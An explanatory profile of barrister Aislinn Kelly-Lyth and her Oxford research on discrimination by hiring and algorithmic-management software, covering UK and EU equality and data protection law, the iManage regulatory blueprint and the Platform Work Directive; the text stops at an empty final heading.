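# Aislinn Kelly-Lyth: from Oxford research on algorithmic management to Blackstone Chambers

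## Legal education and the first article on hiring algorithms, to 2021

Aislinn Kelly-Lyth is a barrister at Blackstone Chambers in London who writes about discrimination by software at work. From 2020 to 2022 she was a researcher at Oxford, where she studied algorithmic management, the use of software to do what managers do, such as hiring, assigning, monitoring, rating and dismissing workers. She considers whether the law already forbids an employer to use software that turns down women, or disabled people, more often than other applicants, and whether a rejected applicant could prove that this had happened. She has been fairly confident that the law does forbid it, while other scholars were pointing to gaps. But she has been pessimistic from the start about whether applicants could prove it, and *Challenging Biased Hiring Algorithms* (2021), the first of her own articles on the subject,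 explains why.

### Education and early work

Kelly-Lyth read law at Cambridge. According to Blackstone Chambers, she graduated with the highest mark in her year and won a university-wide prize. Her CV, Blackstone Chambers' *Aislinn Kelly-Lyth*, also lists the faculty's prize for best overall performance and a prize for labour law. She then took a master's degree in law (LLM) at Harvard as a Kennedy Scholar.

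Her first jobs were mostly in human rights. In 2019 and 2020 she was a legal researcher at JUSTICE, a law reform charity, and worked on its submission to the Independent Review of the Human Rights Act. She taught the law of obligations (roughly, contract and tort) at the London School of Economics in 2020. From 2020 to 2021 she was a researcher at the Global Legal Action Network, which brings international human rights cases. She drafted a complaint about breaches of the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and several of the national offices that handle such complaints accepted it. She also drafted a submission on Irish tax policy to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which later made a recommendation on the subject.

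According to her Blackstone Chambers CV, Kelly-Lyth also represented members of a small union, the Cleaners and Allied Independent Workers Union, from 2020 to 2022. She secured several settlements at early conciliation, the stage before a claim reaches an employment tribunal. During the same years, she was writing about why workers rarely bring claims over algorithms.

Her Oxford post also began in 2020. She worked for the law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl on a project about employment law and algorithmic management, which the Oxford Faculty of Law's page *Aislinn Kelly-Lyth* calls the iManage project. The faculty's notice *Researcher comments on algorithmic management in Chicago Tribune* (2021) records that by June 2021 she had commented for an article on computerised job interviews, which raised the worry that a lack of transparency could lead to discrimination.

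### The law, with an invented example

Lady Hale (2017), giving the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Essop v Home Office*, said that discrimination "ought to be an easy concept" but is not. The law prohibits two main kinds, direct and indirect, and most of Kelly-Lyth's work depends on the difference between them. In an invented example, a retailer has 1,000 applicants for sales jobs, 500 men and 500 women. Software scores each applicant's recorded interview out of 100, and everyone who scores 70 or more meets a manager. That group includes 200 of the men (40%) and 120 of the women (24%).

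In the crude version, the software takes five points off every woman's score. This is direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic (a trait, such as sex, race, disability or age, on which equality law forbids discrimination). In Britain the rule is in section 13 of the Equality Act 2010. Intention does not matter, and *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) stresses this as a difference from American law, under which lawyers tend to assume that the equivalent claim will be hard to prove against an algorithm. In most cases the employer also cannot justify direct discrimination, though there are narrow exceptions, for instance where being of one sex is a genuine requirement of the job, and looser rules for age. The retailer could not defend the five-point deduction by showing that the software picks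 good salespeople.

Without the deduction, every applicant faces the same pass mark, but women still do worse. This may be indirect discrimination. Kelly-Lyth's lecture slides, *Algorithmic discrimination* (2025), take their definition from the EU's Gender Equality Directive, under which indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral "provision, criterion or practice" puts one sex at a particular disadvantage and the employer has no objective justification for it. Using the software counts as a practice. If women had passed at the men's rate, 200 of them would have gone through instead of 120. A rejected woman who can show this disadvantage has a case that the retailer must answer.

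For its defence to succeed, the retailer needs a legitimate aim, such as hiring competent sales staff. Saving money is unlikely to be enough by itself. The retailer must then show that the software is an appropriate means to that aim and a necessary one, meaning that no less discriminatory option would work as well. Finally, the benefit must outweigh the harm. Suppose the vendor also sells an equally accurate version that would have passed 170 men and 150 women. The retailer would still hold 320 interviews, but the gap between men's and women's pass rates would shrink from 16 percentage points to four. If the retailer could reasonably have used that version and didn't, its defence is at serious risk of failing.

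Data protection law also covers this kind of software. In its original form, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) dealt with solely automated decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly significant effects that were taken without meaningful human involvement. It would apply if the retailer's software sent out the 680 rejections itself, but not if a manager really weighed the score alongside other things. An employer could take solely automated decisions only where they were necessary for a contract with the person, where legislation authorised them, or where the person had explicitly consented. When it relied on contract or consent, it had to let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. Britain has since relaxed the rule, as Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports.

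So a rejected woman might get a person to review her interview, but she would not get the 24% and 40% figures she needs for a discrimination claim.

### How the article builds its case

*Challenging Biased Hiring Algorithms* is a thirty-page article in the *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies*. In 2018, before the article appeared, British ministers had rejected a proposed amendment on discriminatory automated decisions at work, arguing that the Equality Act already protected workers from them. The opposition called this picture of the labour market "Panglossian". Kelly-Lyth partly agreed with both sides, concluding that the law does apply to hiring algorithms but that hardly anyone is in a position to use it.

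She begins with hiring algorithms, which many employers now use to assess applications and which can disadvantage women, ethnic minorities and disabled people, among others. This usually happens because of the data the algorithms are trained on. A post on the UK Labour Law Blog (2020) gives the standard example of an employer that trains a system to spot high performers using data about its senior managers. Because those managers are overwhelmingly white and male, the system ends up favouring white men. Amazon scrapped a recruitment tool for a similar reason.

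Bias can also be harder to see. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, imagines a tool that rewards slow speech, active verbs and certain sports. High scorers go on to get good appraisals and quick promotions, so the employer concludes that the tool is accurate. But managers wrote those appraisals, and if they favour men, the tool is accurately predicting whom biased managers will like. Disabled applicants face further difficulty because speech recognition tends to work less well for them and software more often misreads their facial expressions. Because disabilities vary so much from person to person, a system that learns from common patterns is poorly suited to assessing disabled applicants.

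Hiring tools also have benefits. Human recruiters are biased too, so even a flawed tool may be less biased than the people it replaces, and some employers buy one for that reason. The 2021 article therefore treats UK equality and data protection law as trying to balance the harms of hiring tools against their usefulness. Equality law does this at the objective justification stage. Data protection law does it partly through the data protection impact assessment, which an employer must prepare before any high-risk use of personal data. In advice reproduced in WiredGov's *Six things to consider when using algorithms for employment decisions*, the regulator tells employers to ask in that assessment whether AI is a necessary and proportionate solution.

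Under the same test, an employer that could reasonably obtain a less biased and equally accurate system should do so. Citing page 907 of her 2021 article, Kelly-Lyth says that employers should "arguably" also make reasonable efforts to remove bias from the system they have. This follows naturally from the first duty, but her hedge is fair because it is unclear how much effort is reasonable. The answer could differ a good deal between a company that builds its own software and a shop that rents it.

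Philipp Hacker, a legal scholar, argued in 2018 that this balance would usually favour the employer. He reasoned that a tool that predicts well will probably beat any human method, leaving no equally effective alternative. Kelly-Lyth published her fullest reply in 2023. She argued that a court could hold that predicting "culture fit" merely preserves an unequal workforce and is not a legitimate aim. Or it could refuse to accept accuracy on trust and make the employer explain why slow speech matters for the job. She concedes that existing case law may not require such an explanation, but points out that the legislation doesn't rule it out. Her reply describes rulings that judges could make, but Hacker's argument may still be the better forecast of how they will decide, at least until somebody brings a case.

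Kelly-Lyth thinks it unrealistic that a court would order a firm with biased managers to buy a slightly less biased algorithm, even though a duty to use the least biased means available might seem to require it. The firm has other options, such as training its managers or giving their evaluations less weight, but it can't safely ignore bias it knows about.

### Proof without the inner workings

Kelly-Lyth disagrees with the common view that the great obstacle to suing over an algorithm is the "black box", a system so complex that even its developers cannot say why a given applicant failed. She cites page 906 of the 2021 article for the reason, which is that indirect discrimination is about effects. The woman whom the retailer rejected has to show that its software puts women at a disadvantage and that she was disadvantaged herself, but not which feature of her voice or vocabulary lowered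 her score.

*Essop* strongly supports this, although the case did not involve software. The Home Office used a test on which two protected groups did worse, and nobody could say why. As Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Essop v Home Office* explains, the claimants could rely on the correlation, and Mr Essop did not have to identify the part of the test that was at fault. A scoring algorithm is much like that test. An opaque algorithm may even hurt the employer more than the claimant, because the employer has to justify the tool once the burden has shifted. Kelly-Lyth suggests that a court could find justification impossible if the employer cannot explain how the tool works.

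To make this argument, however, an applicant needs the pass rates, which the employer holds. She sees only her own rejection and may not know that software scored her. EU law, from which much of British equality law derives, gives her no general right to make an employer disclose its records, although a court may take into account the employer's refusal to explain itself. In Kelly-Lyth's account, this ordinary secrecy blocks enforcement much more than any difficulty in understanding the software's mathematics.

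Data protection law gives people a right of access only to their own data. Kelly-Lyth cites pages 914 and 921 of the 2021 article for the point that these rights are too individual to yield a comparison between groups. In the invented case, the rejected woman could ask for her score of, say, 64, but she would still not know how the other 999 applicants did. In theory, the applicants could all file requests and pool the results. Kelly-Lyth thinks a class action built this way would face too many practical barriers, which is plausible because people who apply for the same job seldom know each other. That leaves public bodies, which she has continued to regard as crucial and whose role is covered on pages 918 to 923.

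### The transparent recruitment scheme

Kelly-Lyth's proposed remedy in 2021 was a "transparent recruitment scheme" that would give employers an incentive to publish the equality metrics in their data protection impact assessments. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, would run the scheme jointly with the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Equality Act.

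The proposal is modest and well targeted. Many employers that use these tools already have to write an impact assessment, but the GDPR does not require them to publish it and sets no standard format for measuring effects on people's rights. The scheme would make part of that assessment public. It would also take advantage of the records that scoring systems leave, which anyone with access can tabulate more easily than the hunches of forty interviewers. If the retailer joined the scheme and published its pass rates by sex, the rejected woman, a union or a regulator could see the 24% and 40% figures.

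That is also the scheme's weak point, because the retailer would be giving its critics the first half of a discrimination claim. Any incentive would have to outweigh that risk, which it would do most easily for employers with small gaps. Those with the worst figures would have the most reason to stay out, and their applicants would be no better off. The scheme might still do some good by making employers that don't publish look suspicious, but it seems unlikely to reach the employers that matter most. By 2023, Kelly-Lyth had gone further, calling for legislation that would require employers to publish.

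Her diagnosis has held up better than her remedy. Adams-Prassl chose the article for the reading list of the Institute for the Future of Work, a research body, where the institute's *Challenging Biased Hiring Algorithms* commends its "sophisticated analysis". She was working for him at Oxford, so this is not a fully disinterested review. Later findings by the regulator, the ICO, are stronger evidence for her diagnosis. After the law on automated decisions changed in 2025, the ICO looked at how a selection of employers were using automation in recruitment and, as Mondaq reports, found a need for greater transparency and better monitoring for bias.

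Kelly-Lyth later changed her mind about direct discrimination. In the 2021 article she gave it comparatively little weight, and she described equality law as a balance of harms and benefits. That description really fits only indirect discrimination, because the law usually doesn't allow an employer to justify direct discrimination. Two years later she wrote that many European scholars had treated direct discrimination as "less important", and cited page 906 of her own article as one example. By then she was arguing, with Adams-Prassl and the computer scientist Reuben Binns, that some biased algorithms discriminate directly. If the retailer's software did so, the retailer could not defend it by showing that it was accurate or that no better version was on the market.

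## The Oxford project and its proposals for regulating algorithmic management, from 2021

Kelly-Lyth's 2021 article dealt with software that hires people. At Oxford she was also working on how employment law should respond when software takes over the rest of a manager's job, including dismissal. She was one of five people who wrote eight proposals for new legislation as part of the project, iManage. Oxford says the EU has since adopted several aspects of them. That is probably an overstatement, although the team did have contact with the people negotiating the law.

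### The iManage project

The European Research Council, which funds academic research for the EU, gave Adams-Prassl €1.5 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Jeremias Adams-Prassl awarded €1.5m by the ERC for research into AI* (2020). The grant, number 947806, ran from April 2021 to March 2026. The project's premise is that automation has replaced bosses rather than workers, according to the University of Oxford's *iMANAGE*. Software lets an employer control people in much finer detail than a human supervisor could, and makes it harder to say who is responsible for a decision.

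The project had four work packages. CORDIS's *Rethinking Employment Law for a world of Algorithmic Management*, the official progress report, says that most of the effort went into the package on management, control and accountability, which produced the eight proposals. The package on discrimination led to the work on direct discrimination with Reuben Binns. In the package on privacy and data protection, the researcher Halefom Abraha studied how EU countries had used Article 88 of the GDPR, which lets them make more specific rules for employment. The fourth package, a "regulatory toolkit", involved work with public bodies, unions and employers.

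Kelly-Lyth held her post at the Bonavero Institute of Human Rights, part of the law faculty. The Oxford Faculty of Law also lists her as a research fellow of the university's Institute for Ethics in AI and of the Institute for the Future of Work. The faculty's site still listed her as a researcher in 2026, but by then the project's publications described her as a barrister who had worked on iManage before going into practice.

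Some of the work was for a general audience. Kelly-Lyth recorded a podcast on algorithmic management and the gig economy in February 2022, and she, Abraha and Adams-Prassl compiled a list of ten readings for Data Protection Day. One was a report by Worker Info Exchange, a group that had helped gig workers request their data from the platforms. The three researchers called it a "rare insight into the practical inadequacies of data protection rights". Kelly-Lyth had made much the same criticism of those rights in the case of job applicants.

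### Why propose new law at all?

In *Regulating algorithmic management* (2023), Adams-Prassl, Abraha, Kelly-Lyth, Six Silberman (a former trade union official and software engineer) and Sangh Rakshita set out the eight proposals, which they call a blueprint. The same five people edited the special issue of the *European Labour Law Journal* in which the paper appeared (Adams-Prassl, Abraha and colleagues, 2023, *Guest Editorial*).

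Kelly-Lyth signed the blueprint although she argued, in her own article in the same issue, that existing equality law was robust and that policymakers should reinforce it rather than reform it. The blueprint is mostly about harms other than discrimination. It identifies two gaps in the law. One is that employers can now collect so much data that they invade workers' privacy and know far more than workers do. The other is a loss of human agency, meaning that managers no longer really control the decisions made in their name.

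In the Institute for the Future of Work's *Regulating Algorithmic Management* (2023), Adams-Prassl gives an example of the second gap. Workers at a large online retailer claimed it had sacked them for trying to form a union. The company's defence was that local managers neither understood nor controlled the system that sacked the workers. Equality law hardly applies here unless the system treated a protected group worse.

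### One dismissal under the eight proposals

Suppose a warehouse tracks its pickers through their scanners, and its software dismisses anyone who averages fewer than 80 items an hour over a week. One week, a picker's conveyor stops for two hours of every eight-hour shift. She picks 600 items a shift, or 100 for every hour she could work. The software divides by all eight hours, gets 75 and emails her a dismissal.

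Under the original GDPR this is a solely automated decision, so in most cases she could ask for a person to review it. The blueprint would change what happens well before that point. Adams-Prassl restates the proposals in *Regulating AI at Work*, a policy brief of June 2026, partly as draft legal text.

Before buying the software, the warehouse would have to inform and consult the workers' representatives about its design and configuration, which the blueprint calls a human "before the loop". During that consultation, a floor worker might well have pointed out that conveyors break. The warehouse would also need a lawful reason for the tracking. The blueprint allows it only if it is strictly necessary for the employment contract, required by a legal obligation, or needed to protect somebody's vital interests. Consent would not count, since few employees can freely refuse their employer. Nor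 would the employer's "legitimate interests", a flexible ground on which companies often rely. The system would also have to be a proportionate way of achieving its purpose. I doubt that many warehouses could show that timing every scan is strictly necessary, so the limit on lawful reasons may be the most radical of the eight proposals.

Some monitoring would be unlawful whatever the reason. The warehouse could not follow the picker into the bathroom, track her off duty or monitor her conversations with a union representative. It also could not use data, even anonymised data, to predict who was likely to join a union. These bans would not cover counting items on the warehouse floor.

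The picker would learn about the system when she applied for the job, when she received an offer and at least once a year afterwards. The notice would cover the inputs and their weights, the possible consequences, the role of humans and the name of any outside vendor. She could therefore have known about the 80-item threshold, and perhaps about the division by eight. Under the brief's proposal, the notice should also be concise and not overload anyone, which would be difficult with eleven kinds of content.

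The worker's representatives would get the same information and could ask for more. With the workers' consent, they could also obtain individual data in machine-readable form, and they could sue on behalf of a group. If everyone on the broken conveyor scored about 75, the representatives would quickly see it. This addresses Kelly-Lyth's 2021 objection that data rights are too individual to reveal a pattern, though it helps employees much more than rejected job applicants, who usually have no representative.

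Software alone could not then dismiss the worker. A manager, as the human "in the loop", would have to make the decision, and a quick click on "approve" might not be enough. The brief cites *SCHUFA*, a credit-scoring case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision can still count as automated when a person draws strongly on the software's output.

If the manager dismissed her anyway, the picker could demand a written explanation and discuss the facts with a competent person who had authority to act. She could also have the decision reviewed and, if it rested on an error, corrected. These rights put a human "after the loop", and she would probably keep her job at this stage because of the conveyor's maintenance log.

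The eighth proposal puts a human "above the loop", in the form of a yearly algorithmic impact assessment.

### What an impact assessment would contain

Kelly-Lyth wrote separately about this last proposal with Anna Thomas, a founder of the Institute for the Future of Work. Their paper, *Algorithmic management* (2023), sets out criteria for an effective duty to assess, including when an employer should carry out an assessment, who should take part and what procedure to follow. Kelly-Lyth and Thomas see assessments as a complement to legal rules and a source of information for the people who write them. An assessment alone would not make the picker's dismissal unlawful.

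They propose to judge systems against the Good Work Charter, which combines legal and ethical principles for the workplace. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* lists the charter's ten dimensions of good work, including fair pay, equality and autonomy. The charter is the institute's own, and both authors had ties to the institute, so their choice is unsurprising. But using the charter has the advantage of making employers consider issues that a privacy officer would normally leave out.

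Under Adams-Prassl's more detailed brief, the employer would describe the system and evaluate its effects on matters such as earnings, safety, working time and promotion, with figures where relevant. It would list its safeguards and say whether they were working. It would also have to consult worker representatives about the risks and remedies, and record what it had changed in response. The employer would repeat the exercise every year and publish the result without confidential technical and commercial detail, while regulators and worker representatives would see the full version.

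A data protection impact assessment, which the employer need not publish, is narrower in practice. At the warehouse, it would probably cover whether the employer needs to record every scan and how long it should keep the records. The newer kind of assessment would examine how many people the system had dismissed and whether the pace was injuring the remaining workers.

The brief would make publication compulsory, which Kelly-Lyth's voluntary recruitment scheme of 2021 did not. But the brief's list of working conditions does not mention hiring, and an employer might try to redact embarrassing figures as commercially confidential. A woman rejected by interview software could still find that the published assessment left out the pass rates she needed.

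### Objections

Keeping a human in the loop attracts the most criticism. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a trap policymakers fall into when they try to fix an algorithm's failings by adding a person to the process. That person may be no better placed to notice the error, as when a manager has 200 dismissals to approve in a morning and no time to check the conveyor logs.

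Adams-Prassl largely agrees. In the University of Oxford's *The algorithmic boss* he says that a human in the loop "often" won't work and doesn't necessarily protect people from bias or error. The blueprint requires one only for dismissals and relies on its other stages for everything else. This is a reasonable reply, but those stages also depend on people with enough time and authority to disagree with the software, and a legislature can't easily guarantee either.

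Some scholars think the blueprint gives workers too little power. Zoe Adams and Johanna Wenckebach argued in the same special issue for co-determination, under which an employer needs the agreement of worker representatives for certain decisions. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, say that telling workers about a system shortly before installing it gives them no real influence, and call for collective bargaining over its design. The 2026 brief partly addresses these criticisms by treating consultation as a minimum and proposing that countries with co-determination explicitly extend it to algorithmic management. Workers elsewhere would still have no veto.

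Employers are more likely to complain about cost and delay. The brief's best counterexample is BT, the British telecoms company, which consulted its engineers when designing software to assign their repair jobs. BT got its savings, and the engineers kept some say over their schedules. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved the jobs. But it covered only three German firms, and firms that agree to such an experiment may be unusually good at consultation. Neither example is much help in estimating what yearly assessments would cost a small employer that rents its software.

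The blueprint also relies too heavily on rules about dismissal. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, looks at online marketplaces where search rankings and ratings determine which freelancers clients see. A freelancer's invitations can gradually stop over several months without anyone deciding to remove them from the platform. The blueprint's rules on notice and scores would cover such a ranking, but its strongest protection, the ban on automated termination, would not apply.

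### Did the EU adopt the blueprint?

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, regulates companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise work through apps. *The algorithmic boss* says that the Directive adopted "several aspects" of the blueprint, and the two do look alike. But Veale, Silberman and Binns (2023), in *Fortifying the algorithmic management provisions in the proposed Platform Work Directive*, point out that the European Commission's proposal for the Directive, from the end of 2021, already contained ambitious provisions on algorithmic management. The proposal came more than a year before the blueprint, so it is more useful to compare the final Directive with both.

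| Blueprint (2023) | Commission's proposal (2021) | Directive (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring of private conversations or off-duty time | Yes | Yes |
| No predicting of union activity or other use of legal rights | No | Yes |
| No reliance on consent or legitimate interests | Only data strictly necessary for the contract | A recital rules out consent |
| Information for workers and their representatives | Yes | Yes |
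| Only a human may dismiss | No, only review afterwards | Yes |
| Explanation, human review and correction | Yes | Yes |
| Consultation of representatives | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly, published impact assessment | Regular monitoring of effects | Evaluation every two years, and a data protection assessment that representatives can see |

Most of the resemblance already existed in 2021. Some of it is word for word. The Commission's proposal contains the phrase "intrinsically connected to and strictly necessary for", which the blueprint applies to the employment contract. The blueprint probably borrowed this phrase from the proposal.

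The project is more likely to have influenced the ban on predicting union activity and the rule that a human must make dismissal decisions, because negotiators added both after 2021. The timing also fits, since CORDIS records that the team discussed a draft of the blueprint with members of the European Parliament and Commission representatives at a workshop in 2022. The University of Oxford's *Regulating algorithmic management to ensure a fairer future for workers* says that the team assisted legislators during the negotiations and helped with a draft AI bill by the Trades Union Congress, the British union federation. The university commended the team for this work in 2025, naming Kelly-Lyth.

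These accounts come from the team and the university themselves, though, and don't link any particular clause to the blueprint. Unions and parliamentarians had their own reasons to want both additions. The team probably helped, but no one has documented that its proposals were "adopted".

The Directive also covers only platforms, so it does not help the warehouse picker, who is an ordinary employee. Kelly-Lyth, Silberman, Abraha and Adams-Prassl had wanted a broader directive on algorithmic management, and argued for one in *WIRED* in January 2023.

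### Where the law stands in December 2026

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, and about half of the other countries were still debating legislation. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) tags with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

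Germany's upper house was still asking the government for a draft bill in the autumn, according to Bronowicka and Kocher's *Employees without Employers* (2026). DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) noted in May that the government had no plans to extend the rules beyond platforms. The Czech Republic expected its main provisions to take effect in January 2027, according to Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026).

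The EU's AI Act covers ordinary workplaces, but its main duties for employment software have also been delayed. The Act classes most such systems as high-risk and requires human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions already applies. The postponed duties may not help the picker even once they apply, because software that merely divides one number by another is probably not AI under the Act's definition.

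Adams-Prassl's June 2026 brief therefore keeps all eight proposals. It now treats unequal information as a harm in its own right, and recasts the 2023 abstract's right to meaningful review as a right to accurate decisions. It also compares each proposal with existing rules to show that legislators have already accepted something similar. The American examples need care, because the brief's footnotes show that what it calls "employment law in California" is a bill. The brief adopts Kelly-Lyth's position on discrimination, which is that existing law could deal with biased systems, but it operates only after the harm, and claimants often struggle to get evidence.

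A wider EU law may be coming. Adams-Prassl, Abraha and colleagues called for a directive in *Open Letter*. By late November 2026, the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt its proposed Quality Jobs Act in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management.

Neither that Act nor the Directive would bind Britain, where Kelly-Lyth now practises. Adams-Prassl says that people in Britain have had no general right to a human decision since early 2026. A British picker could still ask for human intervention after receiving the email. If the software had dismissed more women than men, she could also rely on the Equality Act.

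## When a biased algorithm discriminates directly: the papers of 2022 to 2024

If the warehouse's software dismissed more women than men, the picker would have to decide which kind of discrimination to allege. The warehouse could try to justify indirect discrimination, but usually not direct discrimination. To prove direct discrimination, though, she would have to show that sex was a reason for her dismissal, and figures showing that women did worse would not be enough. Until 2022 most scholars assumed that claims about algorithms would nearly always be indirect, and Kelly-Lyth's own 2021 article tended towards that view. In her next four papers, three of them co-authored, she argued that this was a mistake. Her argument is strong for software that penalises something only women have or do. It is weaker for software that copies biased managers, and by 2024 she and her co-authors had set that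 part aside.

### Two forms of direct discrimination

Kelly-Lyth, Adams-Prassl and Binns presented *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) at an Oxford seminar in February 2022 and published it online in the *Modern Law Review* that August. In the abstract in the University of Oxford's *Ethics in AI Research Seminar* (2022), they called the usual focus on indirect discrimination "unduly narrow". In the article, they called it "legally flawed", while conceding that indirect discrimination still had an important role.

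The paper builds on a distinction judges had already drawn. In *JFS* (2009), a case about a Jewish school's admissions, Lord Mance said a decision could be directly discriminatory because its ground was "inherently racial" or because the reason for it was "subjectively racial". Kelly-Lyth still quoted the passage in her 2025 lecture slides, but credited it to Lord Phillips.

Direct discrimination is inherent when a decision uses a criterion that is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that an employer that treats a woman worse because she is pregnant discriminates on grounds of sex, whatever it intended. Suppose the retailer's interview software takes four points off any applicant who mentions having gone to a girls' school. A woman who would have scored 72 gets 68 and misses the pass mark of 70. Kelly-Lyth argues that using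 such software is direct discrimination, even though nobody entered the applicant's sex.

In subjective direct discrimination, a protected characteristic influences the decision-maker's reasoning, consciously or not. A manager who sincerely believes he promotes on merit, but marks women down without realising it, discriminates directly. Kelly-Lyth and her co-authors extend this to software trained on his past decisions. They argue that if the software favours typically male traits because he favoured men, it reproduces his implicit bias and the law should treat it the same way. This view is attractive because otherwise an employer could make indefensible decisions defensible just by training a model on them.

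It is unclear how a court would recognise such a case. Slow speech and active verbs might correlate with higher sales because customers prefer to buy from men. Kelly-Lyth thinks that using the software for promotions could then be direct discrimination, because an employer can't rely on its customers' preferences as a defence. She asks how anyone can tell merit from social preference in an unequal society, and leaves the question open. Almost all data about careers come from workplaces that have favoured some people over others, so the argument, if accepted in full, would make most biased hiring software directly discriminatory. Employers could then rarely use the defence of objective justification.

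### Several harmless facts in combination

In 2023, Binns, Adams-Prassl and Kelly-Lyth presented the argument to computer scientists in *Legal Taxonomies of Machine Bias*, a paper at a conference on fairness in computing. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) rely on it in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, partly to argue that the criterion need not be the only or main reason for the decision, as long as it had a significant influence. This threshold fits the courts' decisions best, although they have never laid it down as a fixed rule.

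Several variables can also be inextricably linked to a protected characteristic when a model uses them together, even if none of them is on its own. The 2024 paper gives the example of a boys' school that later admits girls. If the change came in 2000, having gone there is now a weak indicator of a person's sex, and so is being over 45. But everyone over 45 who went there is a man, so a model that rewards the combination gives that advantage only to men.

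This matters because machine learning is good at finding combinations that nobody would think to check. But according to the same paper, British courts require everyone whom the criterion disadvantages to have the protected characteristic. A penalty for attending a girls' school meets that test, but a bonus for old boys does not, because men who went to other schools miss out on it too. A British claimant would therefore do better to challenge a combination that the software marks down than one it rewards.

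### Reinforce the law or reform it?

In her sole-authored 2023 article, Kelly-Lyth makes the argument about direct discrimination part of a larger case for reinforcing equality law rather than reforming it. She points out that most of the supposed gaps in the law are old. Lawyers were arguing about how closely a criterion must match a protected characteristic well before software was involved, and it has always been hard to find out a manager's real reasons for a decision. A 2020 article on the UK Labour Law Blog had reached a similar view of British law, including that claimants would often struggle.

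Her confidence depends largely on judges reading the law as she does, and she concedes that existing interpretations don't seem to cover at least one case. Facial recognition trained mainly on photographs of white men is worse at recognising black women. Kelly-Lyth finds it artificial to deny that a black woman who fails an identity check at work suffers on grounds of race and sex. But if a court treated this as indirect discrimination, a ride-hailing company could argue that it had no other feasible way to keep passengers safe.

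The difference between the two kinds of claim also affects her example of employers A and B. Both know that their managers rate women lower than men. A replaces the ratings with a scoring tool and considers the scores alongside sales figures when deciding promotions. The tool scores women lower too, but by less than the managers did. B has read about biased algorithms and keeps using its managers' ratings.

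Kelly-Lyth expects A to defeat a claim of indirect discrimination if the court accepts that the tool is accurate, because A chose the least biased option available. Here she largely agrees with Philipp Hacker, who would call a tool proportionate if it significantly and verifiably reduced bias compared with human judgement. B might lose if it knew about the bias and did nothing.

Direct discrimination changes this result. Kelly-Lyth says in one footnote that a tool like A's might discriminate directly if its training data were biased, and in another that B's employees have a direct discrimination claim if implicit bias affects their ratings. Both employers could then be liable. But an expert can test A's system, whereas B's managers can usually think of a reason for a low rating. A may therefore be easier to sue, even though it reduced the bias. Kelly-Lyth does not resolve this awkward consequence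 in the article.

A finding of direct discrimination would at least defeat Hacker's argument about predictive accuracy. Kelly-Lyth's main reply to him is that courts could question the employer's aim or demand an explanation of the traits, but this depends on a judge willing to go beyond existing case law. She cites Michael Selmi, who doubts that an American court would accept unexplained accuracy, particularly from a model built on biased data, while Pablo Martínez-Ramil expects most machine learning systems to pass the EU's proportionality test. These questions don't matter if the discrimination is direct. In *Test-Achats* (2011) the Court of Justice ruled against the use of sex in setting insurance premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims.

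#### Who is liable?

Kelly-Lyth argues that an employer is liable if it denied someone an opportunity on grounds of a protected characteristic, whether or not a person was involved. On her view, the employer can't escape liability by blaming the vendor or saying that no human being discriminated. She compares the software to a paper form that deducts five points from anyone who went to a girls' school. The employer would be liable for using that form, whatever the clerk adding up the scores was thinking.

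The wording of the EU directives supports her, because they simply provide that there "shall be no direct or indirect discrimination". Australian law prohibits discrimination by a "person", and Natalie Sheard has questioned whether it covers decisions that software makes alone. Ljupcho Grozdanovski would let employers plead the absence of human agency as a defence. Kelly-Lyth's rule is simpler and gives employers a strong reason to question vendors before buying. It is also hard on small shops, which could be liable for faults in rented software that they had no means of finding.

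#### Disabled workers

Employers must also make reasonable accommodations for disabled people unless the burden would be disproportionate. Kelly-Lyth thinks this duty suits the problem well because it is based on the individual's needs. A tool might work acceptably for disabled applicants on average but very badly for one of them. It might also correctly predict that someone will struggle in a noisy office, even though she would do well in a quiet one. Possible accommodations include extra time, a version of the test that works with a screen reader, or a different assessment.

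Under EU law, the duty to make reasonable accommodation generally begins only when the employer knows about a particular person's disability, and by then it may have bought software with no accessible version. Kelly-Lyth suggests that a claim for indirect discrimination could cover such cases if an equally effective accessible product was reasonably available. She accepts that applicants would still have to disclose their disabilities and that the alternative assessment may not be as good.

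#### Easier to trace, harder to see

Software should make discrimination easier to prove. An investigator can examine a model's training data, but not a manager's memories, and can run the same application twice with one detail changed. If the applicant would have done better without her protected characteristic, Kelly-Lyth argues, the employer has to give an innocent explanation, and it loses the case if it can't explain its own software.

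Yet the applicant is less likely to suspect discrimination by an algorithm than by an interviewer, whose rudeness may give him away. A score of 68 looks much the same whether or not it includes a penalty for attending a girls' school. Kelly-Lyth calls this a paradox, and it is her best reason for wanting employers to publish information about their systems. It also limits what her theory of direct discrimination can achieve, because the evidence needed to prove a claim is on the employer's computers.

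### Proxy capacity and proxy use

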